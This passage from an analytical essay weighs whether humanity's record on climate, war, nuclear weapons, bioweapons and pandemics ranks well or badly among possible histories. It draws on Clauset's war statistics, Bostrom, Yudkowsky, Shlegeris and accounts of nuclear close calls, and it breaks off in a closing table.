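More recent figures are slightly worse. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, close to what climate scientists expect from the 4.5 path. If governments kept their pledges, warming would be between 2.3°C and 2.5°C. The world has avoided the worst path, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have not yet started to fall and reached a record in 2025.

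If we are on the second-best of four paths and count our tie with ourselves as half, our rank is about 63%. But scientists chose the four paths somewhat arbitrarily to cover a broad range and gave them no probabilities, so the paths are not a random sample of histories. Avoiding the 8.5 path is not much of an achievement if it was always unlikely, but if the world would have followed it without climate policy and cheap solar panels, our rank could be well above 63%.

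Some of the good news can't affect our rank. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) long held that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Its latest assessment narrows this to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and gives a 95% chance that the warming would be below 5°C. This lowers our estimate of the existential risk from climate change, because much of that risk came from the possibility that the climate was extremely sensitive. But the planet is equally sensitive in every possible human history, so all of them were safer than we had feared. Emitting less, by contrast, made our own history safer than it would have been.

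### The long peace

Historians call the absence of war between the major powers since 1945 the long peace. It is an obvious candidate for something our world has done well, but large wars are so rare that their absence might be chance. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested that possibility in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained the method again in the book chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

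His data come from the Correlates of War project, which lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x⁻¹·⁵³. Under this law, a war that kills at least 100,000 people is still about 30% as likely as one that kills at least 10,000, and the same ratio applies to each further tenfold increase.

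Clauset asks us to imagine that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If we walked past them in a random order, we would see long runs of tiny people and have no reason to think that the giants had run out. Similarly, a long run of small wars can give us no reason to think that large wars have ended.

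For his main test, Clauset simulated histories in which nothing about war changed in 1945. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of these began between 1914 and 1939. It has only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But 62% of the simulated histories had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

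That 62% includes calm stretches anywhere in the 181 years. To rank histories that branch from the end of the Second World War, we need to know how often this calm would come after it. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report that the Correlates of War data include 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each independently had a one in four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time. On this measure, our history would rank above most of its alternatives even if nobody had become better at keeping the peace.

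This doesn't prove that anything changed in 1945. People started talking about a long peace because they had noticed one, and anyone who searches a long record for its calmest stretch will find something that looks unlikely. Only the 62% figure, not the 6%, accounts for such a search. But the arrival of nuclear weapons is a good reason to look at the years after 1945, whether or not they were calm.

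Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since ruled out that possibility. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who looked only at wars on the scale of the two world wars, estimated 70 to 75 more years.

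Clauset's result doesn't show that peacemaking has failed. With only 95 wars in the data, a test would miss many real changes. He says his model can rule out a dramatic change since 1945, but not a smaller one, and he accepts that there is substantial evidence that mechanisms such as alliances make war less likely. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, he suggested that a model that included who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a trend.

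Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, reached a different result. They had an algorithm search for dates at which the pattern of battle deaths changed, rather than choosing 1945 in advance. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and around 1994, whether or not deaths were divided by world population. The two dates on either side of the world wars suggest that the early twentieth century was exceptionally violent, so the change around 1950 may partly be a return to normal. The search is also difficult with data like these. Most of the methods they tried on artificial data with one known change failed to find the right number of changes.

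Whether war appears to have declined can depend on how it is measured. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) finds that the yearly number of wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90%, from 0.00056 in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000. Clauset objects to this measure because doubling the number of countries roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the rate falls even if wars are as frequent as ever. Wars per country fell by less, from 0.012 to 0.004. He also objects to dividing deaths by world population, since there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to it. For existential risk, though, the share of humanity that dies is the relevant figure, because a war that kills 50 million people is a greater threat to a species of one billion than to one of eight billion.

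Recent figures are bad on any of these measures. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts much smaller conflicts than Clauset does, recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most in data going back to 1946. Deaths in organised violence rose from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Much of this violence was in Sudan. One-sided violence, in which armed groups or governments deliberately kill civilians, caused about 76,500 deaths, more than five times the previous year's total (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*).

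A small war can also become a very large one. Clauset and colleagues find that the fighting in a typical war is about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but wars between states have no such tendency. No war in the data involved a nuclear exchange, so the sizes of past wars are a poor guide to how far the next escalation could go.

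### Easy nukes and other luck

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. Inspectors and spy satellites can look for such plants, which is one reason the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked as well as it has.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, so that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with materials like glass, metal and a battery. No treaty could have stopped everyone who wanted to use such a weapon, and cities might have become impossible to defend. Before physicists did the work, they had no way of knowing that nuclear weapons would be harder to make than this.

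Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white and make people better off, but a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, quotes his hypothesis: if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, policing and global government are limited and people have a wide variety of motives. Devastation means killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade.

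If Bostrom is right, our good record since 1945 partly reflects how hard nuclear weapons are to build. Our success in restricting a weapon that only governments could build is weak evidence that we could restrict one that a student could build.

But this luck can't raise our rank among human histories, because uranium behaves the same way in all of them and nuclear weapons are never easy to make. We are lucky only if we include worlds with other technologies, such as those that a physicist in 1930 could not yet rule out. Even alien civilisations share our physics, although their uranium supplies may differ. Natural uranium on Earth is now about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, but two billion years ago it was nearly 4%. A civilisation on a planet with younger uranium would need to enrich it less.

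The chemist Paul Crutzen described two pieces of luck in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine does. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, Crutzen said, or if chlorine had behaved more like bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s. Chlorine behaves the same way in all human histories, so its relative mildness doesn't affect our rank among them. But chemical companies could have chosen bromine, and in some histories they presumably did. We rank above those histories on outcome, though not on conduct, since nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer.

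*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom's urn makes technology look more dangerous than it is, because one invention can protect people from another, as cheap vaccines can from an engineered plague. Whether an invention is dangerous therefore depends partly on what people have already invented. In the simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it. If people draw them one at a time, the black ball comes first half the time, but if they draw both together, they are never exposed. The paper concludes that faster and broader research can reduce risk, and that the worldwide surveillance Bostrom considers would create dangers of its own. The case for faster research relies on every danger having an antidote that people can use quickly, but even after scientists design a vaccine, factories need time to make the doses.

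Under the same physics, humanity could have made its discoveries in a different order. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split some of its atoms, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. Chemists in Berlin recognised fission only in December 1938, nine months before the war in Europe began. If Fermi's group had understood their own experiment, several governments might have entered the war with bomb programmes four years further along. In our history, the first bomb was built in the last months of the war, and only one country had it when the war ended.

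## The case that we have done worse than most worlds would

Yudkowsky's 2009 post starts with a country where gangs have taken over some cities. Some of these cities are ruled by a single boss, and others have almost no law. Most people would call that country a failed state, so Yudkowsky asked what North Korea implies about the Earth. Perhaps a planet has failed when it can't stop a gang from taking over a whole country.

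He called this the "failed Earth" hypothesis and admitted the analogy is loose, because a failed state has usually failed to join the world economy and the Earth has nothing larger to join. He also preferred "failing" to "failed", because the outcome wasn't settled. The financial crisis made him wonder whether we had failed at a basic task of global economics, much as late Rome never found an orderly way to pass power from one emperor to the next.

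Yudkowsky suggested that if successful Earths have no North Korea, it may be because they never adopted our idea of sovereignty, under which states treat each other's borders as inviolable. He didn't think a mere promise never to fight again would explain it. He argued that in earlier centuries a stronger neighbour would have conquered a state that failed as badly as North Korea or Somalia. Commenters replied that North Korea has one of the world's largest armies, that the Soviet Union had failed to subdue Afghanistan, that conquest stopped being profitable around the First World War, and that sovereignty had not protected Iraq in 2003.

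Yudkowsky also speculated about eugenics. On the most successful Earths, perhaps the ancient Greeks, or somebody like them, understood evolution, and one country bred its people for intelligence until their average IQ reached 140, well before anyone built nuclear weapons. That country might then have conquered the world. He thought the Greeks could easily have got this terribly wrong, and he wasn't recommending it as a policy for them. He suggested that the worst Earths might be those where some group bred warriors instead.

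Several commenters doubted that intelligence would help. One argued that it causes many of our problems and is more dangerous than muscle. Another expected smarter people to invent more complicated laws, organisations and financial products, so that their problems would grow along with their ability to solve them. A third thought that selfish people could doom the planet however rational they were. Governments that took up eugenics in the twentieth century forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, which suggests that our world does not use power carefully.

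A possible history could also lack a North Korea through luck. In August 1945 two American officers, Charles Bonesteel and Dean Rusk, had about half an hour to choose a line between the Soviet and American occupation zones in Korea. They used a National Geographic map and picked the 38th parallel. If the Soviet army had occupied none of the peninsula, there would probably be no North Korea, even if the rest of the world were no wiser than it is in our history.

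North Korea is weak evidence about existential risk, because the poverty and oppression of its people, though terrible, don't threaten humanity's survival. Its nuclear weapons are more relevant, because other governments tried for decades and failed to stop a poor, isolated state from building them.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to know our rank, but he thought we might be in the second-best cluster of Earths, or in the top 10% but not the top 1%. He thought most Earths might live under a world order descended from a church's conquering armies. After visiting the National Museum of Australia, he was shocked at how easily a human culture could go 30,000 years without inventing the bow and arrow. He also suspected that successful Earths might be little better than ours at making advanced AI safe. One commenter complained that he was comparing the real world with a fantasy, when most people in history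 had lived by foraging or subsistence farming.

### Inadequacy and dath ilan

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tried to explain how a civilisation full of capable people can fail at simple things. He calls part of a society adequate at a task if it has already taken the obvious, cheap opportunities. For example, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already used every obvious way to do so.

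He gives three main reasons societies are inadequate. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well, or they may have no reliable way to learn what they need to know. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For example, if researchers take on only projects that earn citations, and funders support only projects that bring prestige, nobody will carry out a project that would save many lives but earn neither. One altruistic researcher or funder can't fix this alone, because the project needs both.

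A society is inadequate if it fails to do what it easily could, and every possible human history might be inadequate by this standard. But our rank among those histories depends only on what varies between them, such as voting systems.

In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy people who look for inadequacy will find it whether or not it is there. He discusses newborn babies in American hospitals who died of liver damage caused by their intravenous nutrition, while a safer product, Omegaven, was illegal to sell across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven from a hospital in Boston, so a cynic would be wrong to conclude that parents don't care about their babies.

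Yudkowsky may himself have been wrong about Japan's economy. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he claimed to have known better than the Bank of Japan, which he thought was printing too little money. He reported that Japan's real output was falling until the bank changed course in 2013, and then began to grow. Matthew Barnett replied in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) that official data show no such fall, except during the global recession. Output grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett saw no significant change in the trend. He doesn't claim that printing more money was wrong, but this was one of the book's two main examples of an outsider correctly judging that experts were failing, and anyone who condemns our whole civilisation has to make many such judgements.

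Yudkowsky has also described a better world in detail, a fictional Earth called dath ilan. He introduced it in an April Fools' Day post in 2014 and later rebuilt it on the premise that its average person is Yudkowsky himself. According to *Dath Ilan*, a guide to the stories, it has a billion people, a single world government and an average IQ of 143, after generations of subsidies for what its people call "heritage optimization". A group called the Keepers, who have more rigorous training in reasoning, acts as a check on the government. Dath ilan's counterpart to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, consulted the Keepers before telling the government about her idea for nuclear weapons.

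*How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects passages about how a fictional society, invented by Yudkowsky, responds to a danger its leaders keep secret. The leaders restrict several technologies, expand surveillance and move about a fifth of the world's smart people to a hidden project. The compiler reports that Yudkowsky confirmed he thinks dath ilan would make advanced AI safe in 97% of worlds. That figure is his judgement about a story, not a measured success rate.

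Some readers were frustrated by Yudkowsky's answers to questions about dath ilan. One complained that he often explained the absence of a problem by saying that people there were good at economics or coordination, without saying how they solved it. Another asked how a secret conspiracy could hold back computing in a free market, where the company with the fastest machines would drive out its rivals. A third thought that cleverer people would be just as stuck, because drug regulators would catch more errors but drug companies would also hide them better. We also have no idea what share of possible histories resembles dath ilan, and if that share is one in a billion, dath ilan's success hardly affects our rank.

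Yudkowsky writes more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (latest version 2025), that our situation is not what a surviving world looks like. In surviving worlds, he thinks, work on the dangers of AI started earlier, half the people going into string theory went into AI safety instead, and key people looked for flaws in their own plans. But he expects humanity to die out in many of the worlds that did better than ours, too. If only one world in a hundred survives, ours could look unlike a survivor and still rank anywhere from the bottom to the 99th percentile.

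### The record of reckless conduct

The case against us can rest on the many dangerous things governments have actually done, without invoking invented societies. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes a Soviet launch system called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the General Staff could not be reached, a few officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to retaliate by launching command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the missiles below.

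Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but they kept people in the system. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack.

The United States and Russia still keep many of their land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one country to the other, so a president who wants to launch before it lands must quickly decide whether the warning is genuine. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government kept the option of launching during an attack but said it did not rely on that option.

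The clearest breach of a promise came from the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document this in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that the programme had also turned smallpox into a weapon, even though the Soviet government had helped to eradicate the disease.

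The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When the philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the body responsible for the convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Governments also had plenty of warning about pandemics. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not prepared. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited to see what would happen instead of acting to contain the virus.

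Scientists did much better, and Britain began vaccinating the public less than a year after researchers published the virus's genome. The record since then is mixed. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it could not open for signature until they agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples. In August 2025 the US government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which were among the first available against Covid, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

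### Shlegeris's bets

Shlegeris had behaviour like this in mind when he wrote the dialogue *How good is humanity at coordination?* in 2020. His opponent in it wants to judge humanity by bets on questions with clear answers, such as how many nuclear weapons would be fired in anger in the fifty years after 1945. Shlegeris says he might have given a 30% chance that none would be, and that it isn't so bad when something 30% likely happens. But he thinks his opponent would have given a 5% chance to many reckless acts that did happen, where he would have given 30%, and he considers that a much worse mistake.

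We can score the two views by comparing how probable the actual outcome was under each. Shlegeris doesn't say what chance his opponent would have given to no use of nuclear weapons, so the 0.9 here is invented.

| What happened | Careful view | Shlegeris's view | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use in war | 0.9 | 0.3 | Careful view, 3 to 1 |
| One reckless act | 0.05 | 0.30 | Shlegeris's view, 6 to 1 |
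| Both | 0.045 | 0.09 | Shlegeris's view, 2 to 1 |

So a single reckless act is enough to outweigh the good outcome, but this result depends on the 30% estimate. Shlegeris concedes that 30% may be too generous to the pessimists, since writers such as Bertrand Russell seemed gloomier at the time. If the pessimists would really have said 10%, the last row becomes 0.045 against 0.03, and the evidence favours the careful view by 1.5 to 1.

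We should multiply by six again for each further reckless act only if, on each view, the acts were independent of one another. Five independent acts would favour Shlegeris's view by 7,776 to 1, or 2,592 to 1 after we allow for the absence of nuclear war. But the Dead Hand and missiles on high alert both came out of the same rivalry, in which each side feared a surprise attack, so we can't treat them as independent.

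Suppose reckless acts happen only in an arms race, where each has an 80% chance of happening. If the chance of an arms race is 6.25% on the careful view and 37.5% on Shlegeris's, each act still has an overall chance of 5% on the first view and 30% on the second. But once we have seen one act, we know that there was an arms race, and each of the others has an 80% chance on both views. Five acts therefore favour Shlegeris's view by 6 to 1, the same as one act does.

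The choice of acts matters just as much. Shlegeris's opponent accuses him of concentrating on the worst examples, and a commenter lists bets he might have lost: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles, international inspections, and the decisions by Libya and South Africa to give up their weapons programmes. Suppose that in 1945 somebody had listed 20 independent reckless acts, each with a 5% chance on the careful view and 30% on Shlegeris's, and that three of them happened. Those three favour his view by 216 to 1. But each act that did not happen favours the careful view by 0.95 to 0.70, and 17 of these reduce the odds for his view to about 1.2 to 1. Adding the absence of nuclear war makes the evidence favour the careful view by about 2.5 to 1. Nobody made such a list in 1945, so we don't know how many reckless acts could have happened and didn't.

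Shlegeris's opponent in the doomsday-machine bet could also have refused to pay, because Perimeter could not fire without a human decision.

### Can we trust the stories?

The opponent in the dialogue distrusts *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), by the former American war planner Daniel Ellsberg, because Ellsberg was an activist and it is hard to know what really happened. Some of his stories are well supported. For example, declassified documents confirm his claim that President Eisenhower had allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington. Well-known stories from other people are less certain. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the code to unlock America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, but the Air Force told Congress that this was never true.

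In his side of the dialogue, Shlegeris also makes the doubtful claim that accidental releases from state bioweapons programmes have killed thousands of people. The death toll at Sverdlovsk, the best-documented case, was far lower.

Even a true story may not show recklessness. One commenter argues that nuclear deterrence requires a government to look ready to fire while having no wish to fire, and suspects that enough smart people were involved to manage this fairly well. That might excuse keeping missiles on alert, but it can't excuse a secret bioweapons programme, which deters nobody.

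Optimists claim that people try harder when the stakes are high. Rohin Shah applies this mainly to accidents, because almost everyone wants to prevent an accident, while some people may want a war. Shlegeris replies that we don't seem to have handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than less important problems. Covid is an imperfect test of the claim because it killed roughly 0.2% of humanity in its first two years, and governments might try much harder against a disease that threatened to kill a third. But governments wasted February 2020, the month when they knew least about how bad Covid would be.

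Shah also points out that optimists have already accounted for human failure. Knowing only that a technology is powerful, he might put the chance that an accident with it causes human extinction at 0.1%. For AI, the technical arguments and the evidence of how badly humanity responds to problems raise his estimate to about 10%, which multiplies the odds by more than 100. To reach 50%, he would need further evidence that is nine times as likely if the pessimists are right as if he is. So when people cite a single example of something going wrong, he is tempted to ask where they think the 10% came from.

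### Would other worlds have behaved better?

Even if the Soviet bioweapons programme was as bad as it looks, its effect on our rank depends on how many other histories have something similar. Suppose we rank histories only on whether a major power secretly breaks a ban on biological weapons, and count ties as half. If 10% of histories have such a programme, ours ranks at 5%. If 60% do, it ranks at 30%, and if 95% do, it ranks at 47.5%, which is nearly average. We can't learn which of these is right from Shlegeris's bets, because he would win the same money if our species were reckless in every history.

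The best evidence is how different governments behaved when they faced similar choices. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so a Cold War superpower could do without one. But South Africa, like the Soviet Union, joined the convention and then ran a secret programme in the 1980s, which suggests that cheating was not unique to Soviet leaders. Britain keeps its submarine missiles at several days' notice to fire, and China long stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so owning nuclear weapons doesn't force a country to keep them ready for immediate launch. South Korea, which had reformed its disease controls after an outbreak of the MERS virus in 2015, tested widely for Covid in early 2020 while the United States was still struggling to produce a working test.

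Better conduct was therefore possible with ordinary people and existing technology. But these countries are all part of the same history. Britain could keep its missiles at lower readiness partly because its American ally did not, and South Korea learned from an outbreak that most other countries escaped. We can't infer from a few governments that were more careful in this history how often the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been careful in the others.

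## What nuclear close calls show

The Dead Hand and the missiles on high alert never caused a war, so their effect on our rank depends on how easily they could have. The best evidence comes from close calls, events that people say nearly caused a catastrophe. Our outcome is unusually good, thanks to luck, if most histories with the same events would have ended in war, but ordinary if hardly any would have.

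Experts disagree about how close these events came to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites one group who think that many incidents came quite close and another researcher who thinks that none since 1945 did.

### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had been out of contact with Moscow for two days by 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. Its officers did not know whether war had begun. The crews of American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface, and did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon.

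The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouts, "We will die but we will sink them all". He then consults his political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decides to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012, summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American planes swept over it with searchlights and fired past it. Savitsky thought the war had started and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairs. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and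 calmed him down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the conning tower. Arkhipov was, but in his only known public account, given in 1997, he did not mention his own role or say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived instinctively and concluded that he was at war. Peace News points out that Orlov and two other officers from B-59 agree that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still underwater, which contradicts Ketov's account. According to Baum and colleagues, the submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose.

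In popular accounts, Arkhipov vetoed the launch. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was on B-59 by coincidence. But sources disagree on whether the officers could fire the torpedo without orders from Moscow.

At least five things would have had to happen for this incident to become a general nuclear war. Savitsky had to stick to his order, the other officers had to let him, the crew had to arm and fire the torpedo successfully, the United States had to reply with nuclear weapons, and the fighting had to spread beyond the sea. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of general war was about 3%, rising to about 33% if each had an 80% chance. Nobody knows which figure is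 nearer the truth, but even 3% is a high risk for a single incident.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Relations between the superpowers were bad, and three and a half weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, so he judged the alarm to be false. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

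The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* claims that Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors, and so averted a panicked retaliation. In *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman writes that Petrov told them the alarm was false. If Hoffman is right, Petrov's superiors knew about the alarm and could have overruled him.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had called the attack real, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, thought this was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet commanders would have launched on satellite data alone, and their ground radars would have detected no missiles. Because Petrov stopped the warning at or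 near his own desk, nobody found out how well the later checks worked.

### Able Archer, 1983

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. In the best-known account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles traces most of this story to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, and he linked them to RYaN, a project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. RYaN's planners wanted to watch for signs such as blood drives, unusually full car parks at government buildings and the mass slaughter of livestock. But they didn't settle on a final list,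 of 292 signs, until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about the project had yet to be made.

Miles also looked at what the Soviet side wrote and did. A Czechoslovak military intelligence report covers the exercise in barely more than a page. East German officers knew the script in advance and had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November, and Gorbachev, a member, said the exercise had never come before the Politburo. The US National Security Council had helped by keeping Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise, to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

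Some evidence points the other way. Soviet forces put nuclear bombers on runway alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. He later became convinced that war had been close. In 1989 the president's intelligence advisory board reopened the matter and concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, though it conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. In 2021 the State Department published documents in which Perroots described Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A month later, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) still treated the scare as a myth.

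Miles has the better evidence about the leadership, although the KGB's own archives remain closed. A bomber alert is a natural precaution against an exercise the other side doesn't fully trust, and it is still several decisions away from an attack. But it also puts loaded weapons in the hands of nervous people, and we can't infer much from the Politburo's calm about what a local commander might have done by mistake.

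### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It flew like a submarine-launched missile that could explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on alert, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Russian satellites found no further missiles, and the alert ended. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the radar operators.

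Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons that day, though elsewhere they decline to judge how close any incident came. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, exaggerated the episode. This is the only one of the four cases in which a national leader reportedly had the means to launch in front of him. But he was reacting to a single rocket, there was no crisis with the West, and satellites showed nothing else.

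### Luck or safeguards

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus' *Why hasn’t the world been destroyed in a nuclear war yet*. Hatfield's *Luck in war* quotes a similar remark by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary. Others think the same events show that safeguards worked, since a second officer calmed the first, a second set of sensors contradicted the first, and nobody fired the weapons.

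The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these two readings in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One school holds that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology safely through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. The other holds that when a system is complicated and its parts affect one another quickly, some accidents are bound to happen, and backups add new ways for it to fail. Sagan chose America's nuclear forces because their good safety record made them a hard test for the second school. He found far more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and sided with the second school.

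A radar station at Thule in Greenland illustrates his argument about backups. In November 1961, American commanders lost contact with the station and with their air defence headquarters at the same moment, which looked like the start of an attack. Bomber crews prepared for take-off until a bomber on watch over Greenland reached the station and found it intact. Both lines ran through one telephone switch in Colorado, which had failed, although the phone company was supposed to have built separate circuits. But in January 1968, another bomber on the same duty caught fire and crashed near the station with nuclear weapons on board. If a weapon had exploded, the loss of the radar could have looked like a Soviet attack.

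Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in a long debate, thought that fear of retaliation kept the chance of nuclear war near zero. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas objects to the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear and that fear produces caution. He studied French views of the Cuban crisis and found especially acute overconfidence in France that nuclear weapons can be controlled. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complains that scholars have left luck out of their accounts, though military leaders have long acknowledged it.

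Leaders also sometimes create the danger on purpose. McDermott describes how decision-makers can gain leverage from a crisis that might slip out of control, because the risk frightens the other side into giving way. An accident during such a crisis results partly from bad luck and partly from policy.

It is often hard to tell whether luck or a reliable safeguard prevented a particular disaster. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that another shift might have raised the alarm. If so, we were lucky that he was on duty. But if nine in ten Soviet duty officers would also have distrusted a report of five missiles, most possible histories would have had the same safeguard. Similarly, Arkhipov may have been on B-59 by coincidence, whereas a rule that officers must agree before firing would protect every submarine.

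### How dangerous was each close call?

Suppose there have been ten close calls, and that each independently had the same chance of leading to war. Suppose too that we compare our history with others that faced the same ten. A history with a war does worse than ours, and one without a war ties with it. Counting each tie as half gives these results:

| Chance that each call leads to war | Chance of no war in ten calls | Our rank on outcome |
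|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
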